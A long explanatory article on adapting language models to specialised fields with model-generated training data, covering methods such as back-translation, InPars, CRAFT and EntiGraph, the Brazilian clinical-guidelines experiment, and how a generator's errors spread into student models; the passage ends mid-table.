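# Adapting language models to new domains with model-generated training data, and how the generator's errors spread

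## What is model-generated training data, and why use it to adapt a model to a new domain?

Model-generated training data, usually called synthetic data, is text written wholly or partly by a language model and used to train a model. Developers often use it for domain adaptation, which is further training that makes a general model better in one field, such as medicine, law or a company's own documents. They use synthetic data when a field has plenty of text but few labelled examples, which are questions or cases that a person has paired with the right answer.

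A hospital may have thousands of pages of treatment protocols but almost no question-answer pairs about them, and a general chat model may get the protocols wrong. Brazil's public health system was in roughly this position in early 2026. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, collected all 178 of the health ministry's official clinical guidelines and tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model of modest size, on what they prescribe. The model answered 27.9% of open-ended questions correctly and scored 59.4% on true/false statements, where guessing gives 50%.

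The researchers then gave the guidelines to four other language models, which paraphrased them, turned them into encyclopedia-style articles and, for half of the guidelines, wrote questions with detailed answers. This turned about 5.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of guidelines into about 70 million tokens of training text. The four models are called the generators, Qwen is the student, and the guidelines are the source documents. This was grounded generation, because each generator worked from the text of a guideline. A generator can also write from memory, which is easier to set up but makes hallucination more likely. Hallucinations are fluent statements that are false or have no support in the source.

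Qwen learned from the 70 million tokens through continued pretraining, which trains a model to predict the next word in plain text. (The other standard method, fine-tuning, uses inputs paired with the desired outputs.) The training text contained paraphrases of the guidelines and articles about them, but no questions. Afterwards, Qwen answered 86.3% of the open-ended questions correctly without access to the guidelines, compared with 80.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger general model. A language model wrote the true/false statements and another graded the open-ended answers, so the scores measure how well Qwen recalls the guidelines as those models interpret them. They don't measure how well Qwen would perform with patients.

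### Why labelled examples are scarce

Contract law provides an unusually well-documented example of what expert labels cost. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes a year-long effort to mark 41 kinds of clause in 510 contracts. Law students trained for 70 to 100 hours before labelling, and three more annotators verified each label. The team valued the roughly 13,000 labels at over $2 million, or about $150 each. This figure is an estimate based on a rate of $500 an hour, not the amount spent, but it indicates the scale of the cost.

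Replacing experts with a model saves a lot of money, but labels that need no expertise are much cheaper, so the saving there depends on the model's price. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of labelling the feature that an opinion is about, paid crowdworkers £0.41 per example for three judgements. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a US cent per example, while GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about 36 cents, which is close to the human price.

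TUM's *Adapting AI Models to Specialized Domains via Grounded Synthetic Data Generation*, the outline of a research project in Munich, attributes the shortage of training data to privacy rules as well as the cost of experts, since real records often exist that developers are not allowed to use. Privacy can also rule out generating the data with an outside AI service. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGE* that hospitals often cannot rely on such services, and so built their method around a 4-billion-parameter generator that a hospital could run itself. *TN-Eval* (2025), a study of therapists' session notes, used public transcripts and included open models that clinics could run on private servers under US health-privacy law.

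Language is another limitation, because most open medical models were trained on English texts. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues found that earlier models either left out Portuguese or were tested in it with machine-translated exams. Portuguese is widely spoken, so smaller languages are presumably even less well served.

### The alternatives

A hospital could pay people to write the examples, at the prices above. It could also wait for better general models, which is a serious option when the documents are public, because the strongest models that Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues tested already answered 70% to 80% of the open-ended questions without adaptation. Waiting does little for private documents, which no general model has seen.

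The main competitor is retrieval. A search system looks up relevant passages when a question arrives and places them in the model's input, and nobody has to retrain anything. The Brazilian experiment included it, with these results for the same 14-billion-parameter model (percent correct):

| What the developers added | True/false statements | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.4 | 27.9 |
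| Fine-tuning on 890 model-written true/false answers | 62.1 | 29.4 |
| Continued pretraining on generated documents | 71.1 | 86.3 |
| Generated documents, then reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 85.4 |
| Retrieval alone | 87.9 | 86.7 |
| Generated documents, reinforcement learning and retrieval | 94.0 | 93.3 |

(Reinforcement learning here means that the student judged true/false statements and received a reward for each correct verdict with a written justification.)

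Retrieval alone did as well as the generated documents on open questions and better on true/false statements, so it is probably worth trying first when the documents are searchable. The case for synthetic data is that its gains add to those from retrieval, and that retrieval is more sensitive to how the search is done than the table suggests. When the researchers replaced search by meaning with search by keyword, retrieval alone fell to 58.2% on the open questions. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier experiment on news articles, found that fetching the single best-matching article worked nearly as well as giving the model the correct one, but splitting the articles into pieces and fetching five of those did markedly worse. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) adds that a model with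 partial knowledge may give a confident wrong answer instead of searching, though this matters only where the model decides when to search.

The remaining option is to skip the generator and continue pretraining on the raw documents, but the results are mostly disappointing. In the news experiment, the student was Llama 2, whose training data ended before the events. Training on 117 unaltered articles improved its answers only modestly, and adding varied rewrites of the same articles helped a good deal more. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, found the same pattern with four-option questions about events of 2024 that require combining several facts. Llama2-7B initially scored 28%, barely above chance. It scored 33% after continued pretraining on the raw documents, 67% with retrieval, and 83% after fine-tuning on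 model-written questions.

Some of the 83% reflects test technique. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both used the same passages, and the fine-tuned student model had also practised the four-option format. The weak result for raw documents is easier to believe, since two groups found it with different texts and different tests.

### Teaching a task, teaching facts

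Generated data serves two purposes, which are easy to confuse. Input-output examples can teach a task, such as choosing which clauses to extract from a contract, laying out a discharge summary, or deciding when to answer "false". Documents can teach knowledge, such as what a clinical guideline prescribes for children under five.

The table above separates them fairly well. The 890 true/false answers, which GPT-5.2 wrote with the guidelines in view, taught the student how to argue for a verdict but barely changed its knowledge of other guidelines. After continued pretraining on the generated documents, the student could recall most of what the open questions asked for, but it lagged on true/false statements. It also called too many of them true. That share rose from 50% to 59%, when exactly half were true. Training it to give verdicts then raised its accuracy by nearly 13 points and removed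 most of this bias. The student seems to have already known the facts but not learned to use them to reject false statements.

The format of training data doesn't reliably indicate its purpose. *EmbGen* (2026) describes two systems for teaching a model knowledge: EntiGraph, which writes plain text about how the people and things in a small set of documents relate, and Knowledge-Instruct, which writes facts as instruction-response pairs. Question sets drawn from documents usually serve more than one purpose. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a medical model, developers gave a generator one full guideline at a time and asked for ten multiple-choice cases answerable from that guideline alone. Four clinicians rewrote the generator's instructions beforehand, which was an efficient use of scarce expert time.

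It also matters which model generates the data. If it is stronger than the model being trained (the student), it is called the teacher, and the process is called distillation. A teacher can pass on knowledge or skills the student lacks. When a model writes its own training data, anything new must come from source documents, a filter that discards bad examples, or a hint. In *Lecture 7* of a course on model training, Lambert describes how the leading labs, which have no stronger model to copy, use hints. They show a model a hint about its mistake, then train it to produce the corrected answer without the hint.

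A model can still learn from training data it wrote itself. When Qwen wrote its own study material from the Brazilian guidelines, its score on open questions rose from 27.9% to 50.1%. With material from any single outside generator, it scored 64% to 67%. Abonizio and colleagues attribute the difference to length, because Qwen's texts were less than half as long as the others and left out dosages and monitoring intervals. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from the generator's ability and how much from the amount of detail in its texts.

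### A short history

The idea is older than chatbots, and over time people have written less and less of each training example.

Training on model-generated data took hold in machine translation. A translation system learns from sentence pairs, which are scarce, while text in a single language is abundant. Back-translation turns that text into sentence pairs. To train an English-to-German system, developers run real German sentences through a German-to-English system, then use the machine's English as the input and the original German as the target. Researchers first tried this on statistical systems around 2009 to 2011, according to *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (2019). Sennrich, Haddow and Birch applied it to neural networks in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015). For Turkish to English, with only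 320,000 human sentence pairs, back-translation added an average of 2.7 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. They also adapted an English-to-German system from news to TED talks. Training on back-translated talks added 1.2 points, compared with 2.9 for real translations of the talks, so the synthetic data provided about 40% of the benefit.

Only the input was synthetic. Even when the machine's English was clumsy, the student learned to write German from text written by people. Most later methods lack this protection because they train the student on outputs written by a model.

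In 2019 and 2020, researchers applied the technique to question answering. A generator took a passage and wrote a question whose answer was a phrase in that passage. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) added a check that became standard, which keeps a question-answer pair only if a model given the passage and the question produces the same answer. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (Puri, Spring and colleagues, 2020) reported that a model trained on 20 million generated questions got 88.4% exact matches on the SQuAD reading test, compared with 87.7% for a model trained on SQuAD's 87,599 human-written training questions. The method still depended on human labels, because the generator had itself been trained on those 87,599 questions.

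Researchers soon used generated data to adapt models to new domains. In *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (2020), Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues needed only unlabelled passages from the new domain to raise exact match scores by more than 4 points on both biomedical and news questions. *End-to-End QA on COVID-19* (2020) applied the approach to coronavirus research, a literature that had hardly existed a year earlier.

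In *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 wrote the instruction, input and answer for each training example. Starting from 175 human-written tasks, it produced 52,000 instructions and was then trained on its own output. Its score on unseen tasks, again a measure of word overlap, rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of a version that OpenAI had trained with human annotations. When one co-author checked 200 of the examples, only 54% were valid in every part. The training could still help because GPT-3 had mostly rambled before it and did not stop where it should. Partly correct examples are good enough to teach a model what an answer looks like, but not to teach it facts such as dosages.

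Lambert writes that generating data for general-purpose training became reliable only with GPT-4-class models, and that the leading models now need such data to stay at the frontier. The most extreme case so far is *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities. It expanded some 58,000 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens and trained a family of small models on nothing else, then used the same method to make a telecommunications model. The general models came within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests after training on less than an eightieth as much text.

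### Needed most where it knows least

Developers adapting a model to a new domain want a generator because the field has few labelled examples, but the generator's own training often covered such fields badly too. General-purpose training mostly avoids this problem. The Munich project outline notes that the generators are typically not domain experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) tested models on five datasets that specialists had labelled, gave the models the full labelling instructions, and reported that they fell short where the task needed specialist knowledge. Newer models have surely narrowed that gap, but the Brazilian figures suggest that much of it can remain in a specialised part of a field. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 70% of the open questions unaided, so if it had written the training answers from memory, about three in ten might have been wrong.

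Results from Li and colleagues suggest a rough upper limit on how well a student model can do with such data. Their small generator averaged 62.5% on five medical tests. They used it to write training data from memory and a few sample questions, following five published methods. The best student trained on this data scored 63.7%, about the same as the generator.

Grounding the generator in source documents loosens the constraint, because a generator with the guideline in its input has to read it correctly rather than remember it. How much this helps depends on what the documents contain. In the same comparison, methods that write from source texts did worse than writing from memory, at 46% to 50%, but the source texts were short dictionary definitions of medical terms, with little in them to learn. Specialists also train to read the documents in their field, and a generator may drop an exception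 that any pharmacist would notice or take a technical term in its everyday sense.

Other training examples will tend to contradict a mistake the generator makes at random, but none will if it misreads the same term every time. For the related task of collecting preference judgements, Lambert passes on the rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic data has little noise and a lot of bias.

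## How are questions, answers and instructions generated for a domain with few labels?

A generated training example mixes real and invented parts. The real part may be a handful of expert-written examples or a document from the field, and a generator invents the rest. Most developers use one of four procedures, which leave room for false answers in different places:

| Starting point | What is real | What the generator invents | How a false answer gets in |
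|---|---|---|---|
| A few examples | The examples | New questions and answers | The generator misremembers, or writes a question with no single right answer |
| A passage from the domain | The passage | The question, and often the answer's wording | The question and answer don't match |
| A document that people will search for | The document | The search query | The document doesn't answer the query, or a supposedly irrelevant one does |
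| Web texts similar to a few examples | The examples and the texts | The question, the answer and the wording | The text is wrong or off-topic, or the generator distorts it |

### Prompting from a few examples

In the simplest procedure, a developer writes perhaps eight questions with answers, called seeds, then puts some of them in a prompt and asks the generator for more like them. Repeating this produces thousands of examples, with answers that come from the generator's memory. Self-Instruct, described earlier, works this way.

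In *CRAFT Your Dataset*, Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues applied Self-Instruct to biology and printed two of the multiple-choice questions it generated to illustrate its faults. One asks for a characteristic feature of prokaryotic cells, such as bacteria, and the marked answer is "The cell wall is absent." Most bacteria have a cell wall, and the other three options are also false, so the question has no right answer. The other asks for a function of the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes inside cells. The marked answer is protein synthesis, but another option, storing and transporting lipids, is also right. Both questions are properly formatted, so only someone who knows biology would notice the errors.

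### Writing a question and answer from a passage

For the domain adaptation described earlier, Shakeri and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a small model by today's standards, on human-written questions about Wikipedia, then gave it 100,000 unlabelled passages from each new domain. BART generated a question from each passage, then an answer from the passage and question together, repeating this ten times per passage. The researchers discarded the 10% to 15% of pairs whose answer did not appear word for word in the passage, and kept the five answers per passage to which BART had assigned the highest probability.

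BART generated better training data when it wrote the question before the answer. When it chose an answer first and then wrote a question to fit it, the student got 39.5% exact matches on biomedical questions, below the 44.4% it got from the human-written Wikipedia questions alone. When BART wrote the question first and the answer in a separate step, the student got 46.7%. The researchers think that answers chosen before the question tend to include stray words or end too early.

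One of their passages shows how an error can survive. It is the abstract of a study on whether activity of the gene keratin 20 (K20) in the lymph nodes is a reliable sign that colorectal cancer has spread. The researchers examined 289 lymph nodes from 41 patients without cancer and found K20 activity in only one node. They reported a specificity (the share of cancer-free cases that a test correctly clears) of 97.6%, with 95% confidence limits of 87.1% to 99.9%.

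From this, BART generated the question "What was the 95% confidence range of the mutation analysis?" and the answer "87.1-99.9%". In the training example, the abstract and the question are the input and the range is the output.

BART copied the figure exactly from the abstract, but the figure describes the specificity of K20, while the mutations that the abstract mentions are in a different gene, K-RAS. Checking that the answer appears in the passage can't catch this error. Asking another model to answer the question from the passage might not catch it either, because nothing else in the printed part of the abstract looks like a confidence range. The harm probably depends on how the example is used. A student that sees the abstract during training may learn only that a loosely matching number is an acceptable answer. If the developer removes the abstract to train a closed-book student, the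 example teaches it a false fact about a cancer study.

Generators now write much better questions, but the procedure has changed less. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a large model, GLM-5.2, write up to three questions per document, each with at least seven criteria for a good answer. A teacher then answered the questions with access to the document. In an unusual earlier step, GLM-5.2 had changed the names and numbers in every document so that the teacher would have to read it rather than rely on memory. The teacher also answered each question without the document, and the researchers kept only the questions where the document made a large difference.

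The students therefore trained on deliberately false documents. This does little harm when the goal is to teach a model to work from whatever document it receives, but it would be a bad way to teach the documents' contents.

### Writing search queries for documents

Retrieval systems also need domain training data. Many use keyword search to fetch perhaps a thousand candidate documents, then sort them with a reranker, a model that scores how relevant each document is to the query. Training a reranker requires queries paired with relevant and irrelevant documents, and nobody has collected these for a new domain.

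In *InPars*, Bonifacio, Abonizio and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write search queries for real documents from a new collection. Each prompt contained three examples of a document with a matching query, followed by the document that needed one. They counted that document as relevant to the new query. To get an irrelevant document, they ran a keyword search with the query and picked one of the top 1,000 results at random.

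Nobody checked either label. GPT-3 may write a query that its document doesn't answer, and the randomly picked document may answer the query, which teaches the reranker to rank a relevant document lower. This second error is more likely with broad queries, and GPT-3 wrote some, such as "what is the fda". To get more specific queries, the researchers used a prompt that presented ordinary search-engine queries as bad examples and fuller, hand-written questions as good ones.

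Generating 100,000 queries cost $100 to $300. The researchers kept the 10,000 to which GPT-3 assigned the highest average log-probability per token, and used them to further train a reranker already trained on about half a million human-labelled pairs from web search. On a search test for coronavirus research, the reranker's score rose from 0.795 to 0.847, where 1 means that the top ten results are in the ideal order. On ordinary web search, it became slightly worse. Generated queries therefore seem most useful in fields that the human-labelled data doesn't cover. A follow-up, *InPars-v2* (2023), replaced GPT-3 with an open model and used a reranker to select the best queries.

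### Finding human-written texts and rewriting them

A developer who has a task in mind but no collection of documents can use CRAFT, a method from Ziegler and colleagues. The developer writes 8 to 32 examples, each consisting of a text, a question or instruction about it, and the desired output. CRAFT then uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to find the closest matches to these examples among 383 million documents from web pages, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and WikiHow. A generator rewrites each match as a new example, with three of the developer's examples in its prompt to show the format.

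The student, Mistral 7B, scored 65.7% on biology questions after training on 32 hand-written examples and 80.4% after training on 25,000 generated ones. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, its score rose from 39.1% to 48.0%. The generator was a chat version of the same model, so a stronger teacher can't explain the gains. A student trained on 1,192 human-written biology questions scored 92.7% on the biology test, but that test came from the same source as its training questions. On four other biology tests, this student averaged 65.8% and the one trained on generated data averaged 66.5%.

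Examples generated from human-written text can still contain errors. One generated question asks which organism formed the first stromatolites, layered rocks built by microbes, "approximately 2 billion years ago". The marked answer, cyanobacteria, is the standard one, but the oldest widely accepted stromatolites are about 3.5 billion years old. The date may come from the web page or from the generator. Someone checking only the answers would miss this error because it is in the question.

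The search can also run out of relevant pages. When Ziegler and colleagues generated cooking recipes, the student got worse as the dataset grew to 25,000 examples. The search returned pages that were less relevant, and the generator turned them into vague instructions, such as to make a dish from whatever is in a well-stocked pantry. A judge model compared a sample of outputs from each dataset with another model's answers to the same instructions, and preferred the dataset's outputs about 40% of the time for the small datasets and 30% for the largest.

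### New answers, rephrased questions or new questions

*Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs* (Chan, Pu and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to generate training data from some seed questions on a limited budget. In the paper's example, the seed question is how many times Earth rotates on its axis in one day. The generator can write another explanation that leads to the same answer, rephrase the question, for instance by asking about a 24-hour period, or write a new question with a different answer, such as how many times the Moon rotates while orbiting Earth twice.

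The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to generate data for a much weaker student, Llama 2 7B, in maths, database queries and school science. The student began at 15.0% on the maths test and ended with these scores (percent correct):

| Seed questions | What the generator wrote | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | New answers | 25.9 | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| 100 | Rephrased questions | 27.5 | 37.7 | 41.7 |
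| 100 | New questions | 26.8 | 40.3 | 53.5 |
| 7,500 | New answers | 29.6 | 52.8 | 65.8 |
| 7,500 | Rephrased questions | 31.1 | 50.5 | 67.6 |
| 7,500 | New questions | 27.8 | 53.1 | 68.2 |

Generating new questions instead of new answers to the seed questions made little difference when the dataset was small or there were thousands of seeds. With 100 seeds and 100,000 examples, the student model scored 21 points higher when trained on new questions than on new answers. At that size, the new-answer dataset had about a thousand answers to each seed question, and adding more had stopped helping.

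The table compares equal numbers of examples, which makes new questions look better than a comparison of equal numbers of model calls would. A new answer takes one call, whereas a new or rephrased question takes two, one to write the question and one to answer it. After adjusting for this, Chan and colleagues found that new answers worked best when there were few calls. With 100 seeds, writing questions became better at somewhere between 27 and 51 calls per seed, or about 3,000 to 5,000 calls in total. With 1,000 seeds or more, the switch came at about 17 calls per seed on average.

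A domain with few labels will usually be past that point, because 5,000 calls are cheap and seeds are expensive. New questions are also the hardest to check, because no expert has answered them. An expert's answer to the original question can be used to check new answers to it, and usually answers to a rephrased version too, unless the rephrasing changes the meaning (by turning "under five" into "up to five", for example).

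### Getting variety from a few seeds

A generator repeatedly given the same few examples tends to reuse their topics and phrasing. *PANGEA* identifies this as a basic limit on the variety and quality of data generated from a handful of domain examples. It therefore adds large, unrelated public datasets to give the generator more varied material. The method was effective in tests on maths, medical and financial questions.

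Results from Chan and colleagues suggest that the variety seeds contribute matters more in maths than in database queries. In maths, 100,000 examples with new questions gave a score of 53.5% when generated from 100 seeds and 68.2% from 7,500, so generating many examples did not make up for having few seeds. In database queries, the scores were 71.2% and 74.1%, a gap of about 3 points. CRAFT gets most of its variety from web texts and depends less on the seeds. Increasing the seeds from 8 to 32 changed its medical and commonsense scores by less than a point, though its biology score rose from 74% to 80%. Ziegler and colleagues advise that the hand-written examples cover different parts of the field, such as genetics, anatomy and physiology.

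Choosing seeds that match the student's current weaknesses also helps. Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in rounds in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*. In each round, the student answered the seed questions, and the researchers picked the 1,000 on which it was least certain, meaning it gave a low probability to the words of its own answer. The teacher wrote and answered a new question modelled on each of these. The researchers then retrained the student from its original state on all the examples so far.

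On four maths and logic datasets, choosing seeds at random took 33% to 100% more generated examples to match the best selection method. Uncertainty was the most reliable criterion overall. Having a judge model grade the student's answers took far more compute and did no better. Seed selection works because difficult seeds tend to produce difficult new questions, although the link between any single seed and its new question is weak.

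The teachers in this experiment, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are much stronger than the students at school maths. In a specialised field, questions that are hard for the student may also be hard for the teacher, and the method would then concentrate its budget on the questions the teacher is most likely to get wrong. Kessler and colleagues did not test this case.

### Choosing the generator

How good a generator needs to be depends partly on what it writes. For search queries, Bonifacio and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 model, with an estimated 175 billion parameters, was only marginally better than one with 6 billion. Chan and colleagues had weaker models write the maths questions while the 70-billion-parameter model still answered them. Rephrasing existing questions worked about as well with a weak model, but when Llama 2 7B wrote new questions, the student's accuracy was about 15 points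 lower than with the other models.

Training on answers from a stronger teacher model can produce a weaker student. Wu and colleagues had three teachers answer the same questions about documents and trained a copy of Qwen3.6-35B on each set of answers. They tested the students on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that require a model to apply information from a long document. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion. Qwen3.6-35B scored 13.7% without this training.

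| Teacher | Teacher's score (%) | Student's score (%) | Teacher's reasoning (median tokens) | Student's reasoning (median tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |

The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, produced the weakest student. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of reasoning each model writes before its answer. The students copied the length of their teachers' reasoning, but Kimi-K3's student did not acquire the skill that let Kimi-K3 reason briefly. In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbour who helps install a doorbell but refuses to answer personal questions. The user had lost a screw and asked whether the neighbour had one at home. Kimi-K3's student reasoned for 155 tokens, overlooked the rule about personal questions and failed. Qwen's student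 reasoned for 408 tokens, went through the rules one by one and passed.

Three teachers are too few to establish that length is the cause. The best teacher belongs to the same Qwen family as the student, which may have made its writing easier to learn regardless of length. Later training can also remove part of the difference. After reinforcement learning on the same questions, the students of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 scored almost the same on CL-bench (24.5% and 24.6%), but Qwen3.8's student still led by 13.8% to 9.1% on a related test that uses everyday material.

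Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, tested the effect of writing style more directly. They trained a student model, Qwen3-8B, that already reasoned at length before answering. The training data were solutions to programming problems written by GPT-OSS-120B, which is much better at programming. The student's score on OJBench, a set of contest problems, fell from 18.75% to 8.73%.

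Their remedy, TESSY, has the student and teacher models take turns writing each solution, up to 20 tokens at a time. The student writes the final answer and the connecting phrases, such as "Okay, let's see", while the teacher writes the steps that solve the problem. Small helper models cut the text off where it switches between connecting phrases and problem-solving steps. Training on this mixed text raised the score to 25.43%, even though the teacher had written up to 78% of the tokens.

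Results with other teachers support the view that a mismatch in style does harm. TESSY's advantage over text from the teacher alone was about 17 points with GPT-OSS and 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1, but only 1 with a larger model from the student's own family. Style probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, though. When the student saw the teacher's answer and then wrote out a full solution in its own words, training on that text still lowered its score to 14.22%. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the two models together also scored 11 points higher on OJBench than GPT-OSS alone, perhaps because the student's phrases led the teacher to finish sooner. Some of TESSY's gain may come from more of the solutions being correct.

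The problem seems to be worst for student models already trained to reason in their own style. A version of Qwen3-8B without such training improved when trained on the same GPT-OSS solutions, though it remained well below the ordinary Qwen3-8B. In early trials with the older Llama 2 as the student, Chan and colleagues found that answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B worked about equally well.

A teacher's own test score is therefore a poor guide to how well its student will do, but a small trial can be informative. When Wu and colleagues used Qwen3.8 as the teacher, the student model scored 20.2% after training on 1,000 examples and 22.8% after training on all 9,625. A developer could generate a thousand examples with each candidate teacher, train a student on each set and compare the students. This requires test questions with trustworthy answers, and providing those answers may be the best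 use of the few expert labels available.

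## How can a small set of documents be turned into enough text to learn from?

A developer may want a model to learn what a few hundred documents contain, so that it can answer questions without looking anything up. This is difficult because the documents mention most facts only once or twice, and a language model has to be trained on a fact many times, in different forms, before it can use it reliably.

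### Why one reading teaches so little

Suppose a guideline contains the sentence "The first treatment for disease X is drug Y" and nothing else about either. Training a model to predict the next word in this sentence makes it more likely to produce "drug Y" after "The first treatment for disease X is". It does little to help the model answer what drug Y treats, because the model never had to predict the disease from the drug. Models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which researchers call the reversal curse.

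Training on the same sentence again mostly teaches the model its wording. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) write in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied versions of each fact. Well-known subjects such as linear algebra have them, because they appear in textbooks, lecture notes, forum discussions and computer code. A new area of mathematics may exist only in a few textbooks, so the researchers set out to generate the varied text that such subjects lack.

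### EntiGraph

The EntiGraph method has two steps. First, a generator lists a document's entities, meaning the important people, places, objects and ideas in it. Under the instructions reprinted in *KItCAT* (2026), which reuses the method, the generator summarizes the document and then lists as many entities as possible.

In the second step, the generator receives the whole document again with two or three entities from the list, and writes about how they relate in that document. Given a linear algebra textbook and the pair "vector" and "linear space", it might explain that a vector is an element of a linear space. The generator does this for many pairs and triplets. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so even a short article can yield a great deal of text. Working through the list of combinations also keeps the generator from repeating the same points.

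Yang and colleagues tested EntiGraph on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset of 265 articles and short books with 4,609 four-option questions. Many of the questions make sense only with the text at hand ("What does the author think about..."), so the researchers added the title and author to each. GPT-4 turned the 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million, about 350 times as much. The student, Llama 3 8B, went through this text twice, mixed with some general text to preserve its other abilities. The results were as follows (percent correct):

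| Model | Access to the source texts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.49 |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | None | 56.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieval | 60.35 |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | Retrieval | 62.60 |
| GPT-4 | None | 51.30 |
| GPT-4 | Full text supplied | 86.09 |

The student's score rose by roughly the same number of points with each doubling of the generated text, up to 455 million tokens. Training on the 1.3 million original tokens instead lowered its score. The researchers suspect that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts damaged the student's general English, and that the texts had too little variety to teach it much.

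They also tried paraphrasing, with three fixed prompts for easy, medium and hard rewrites. Scores rose much more slowly than with EntiGraph, and the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. A likely explanation is that a paraphrase keeps the source's arrangement of facts, while EntiGraph brings together facts that may be pages apart. The slower rise is probably not due to paraphrases staying too close to the original wording. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis by the paper's first author, found that with both methods only 3% to 4% of four-token sequences in the generated text also appeared in the source, and under 1% of eight-token sequences.

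In the thesis's second test, on 15 lecture transcripts from technical Coursera courses, EntiGraph raised the student's score on exam questions from 48.26% to 53.87%. The material was harder and the gain smaller than in the first test, but the source was only 124,000 tokens.

Retrieval alone beat EntiGraph alone by about 4 points, but the conditions favored retrieval. The questions named the article and its author, and the search returned a passage from the right article 99.6% of the time. Llama's limited ability to understand the passages evidently kept the score at 60%, since GPT-4 scored 86% with the full texts. Adding EntiGraph training to retrieval raised the score by another 2 points. The two methods work together, as in the Brazilian experiment, though here the extra gain is small given that it took 455 million tokens of text generated by GPT-4.

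### Why the gains slow down

Yang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why EntiGraph helps even though it is not supposed to add facts that the documents lack. In this model, entities are points in a network, and each relation in the documents is a one-way link between two of them. The student memorises every link it trains on and infers nothing by itself.

One chapter of a guideline might link drug A to disease B, and another might link disease B to organ C. These are two of the six possible links among the three entities, counting both directions, so a student model trained on the documents learns a third of the total. In each round, the simulated EntiGraph picks one of the six at random and looks for a chain of links from the first entity to the second. If it picks A to C, it finds the chain through B and writes about it, and the student learns the link. If it picks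 C to A, there is no chain and nothing happens.

The chance of picking "A to C" is one in six, so the chance that the student still lacks this link after t rounds is (5/6)ᵗ. Its expected score is therefore:

1/3 + 1/6 × (1 − (5/6)ᵗ)

The score climbs from a third towards a half and stays there, because no chain leads backwards. (The real method is more generous, since a passage about A and C can describe their relation in both directions.)

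In a larger network, some links arrive sooner than others. When EntiGraph follows a long chain, the student learns a link from the first entity to every entity along it. Add a symptom D after organ C, and there are 12 possible picks. Two of them ("A to C" and "A to D") now teach the link from A to C, but only one teaches the link from A to D. Links that lie on many chains arrive early, and the score rises fast. Growth then slows, because most picks produce links the student already has and the missing ones turn up rarely. It stops once the student has every link that a chain can reach. The general formula adds up groups of links that arrive at different speeds:

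score after t rounds ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links in the documents, C is the share that chains can add, μₖ is the proportion of those in group k, and aₖ is the chance that one round adds a given link from that group.

The formula closely fits the scores measured up to 455 million tokens. The fit is weak evidence for the explanation, because a formula with so many adjustable parameters could fit almost any curve that rises and then flattens. The measurements also ended before the scores reached any plateau.

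A more serious simplification is that every inferred link in this model is true, so the student can't learn a false one. Real chains of inference often lead to false conclusions. If drug A treats disease B, and disease B damages organ C, it doesn't follow that drug A protects the organ, and it may even harm it. The paper illustrates the growth curve with a network of 100 entities whose documents contain about 3% of the possible links. By the paper's formula, chains could eventually reach nearly 90% of them, so almost everything this student ends up knowing is inferred. A real generator has the document in view and can use it to detect a false inference. When the researchers checked a sample of factual sentences by hand, about 94% had support in the source.

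### Letting a model choose how to study

EntiGraph rewrites every document in the same way, whereas in Active Reading a model chooses the approach for each document. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) ask a generator for strategies that would help someone learn and remember a particular document, such as putting a historical period on a timeline. The generator then writes a separate text using each strategy. In a second version, the prompt also describes the coming test, such as a trivia competition, and the generator first writes questions that might appear in it.

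The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each method. They tested it on obscure facts from Wikipedia and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings (percent correct):

| Training text | Wikipedia facts | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
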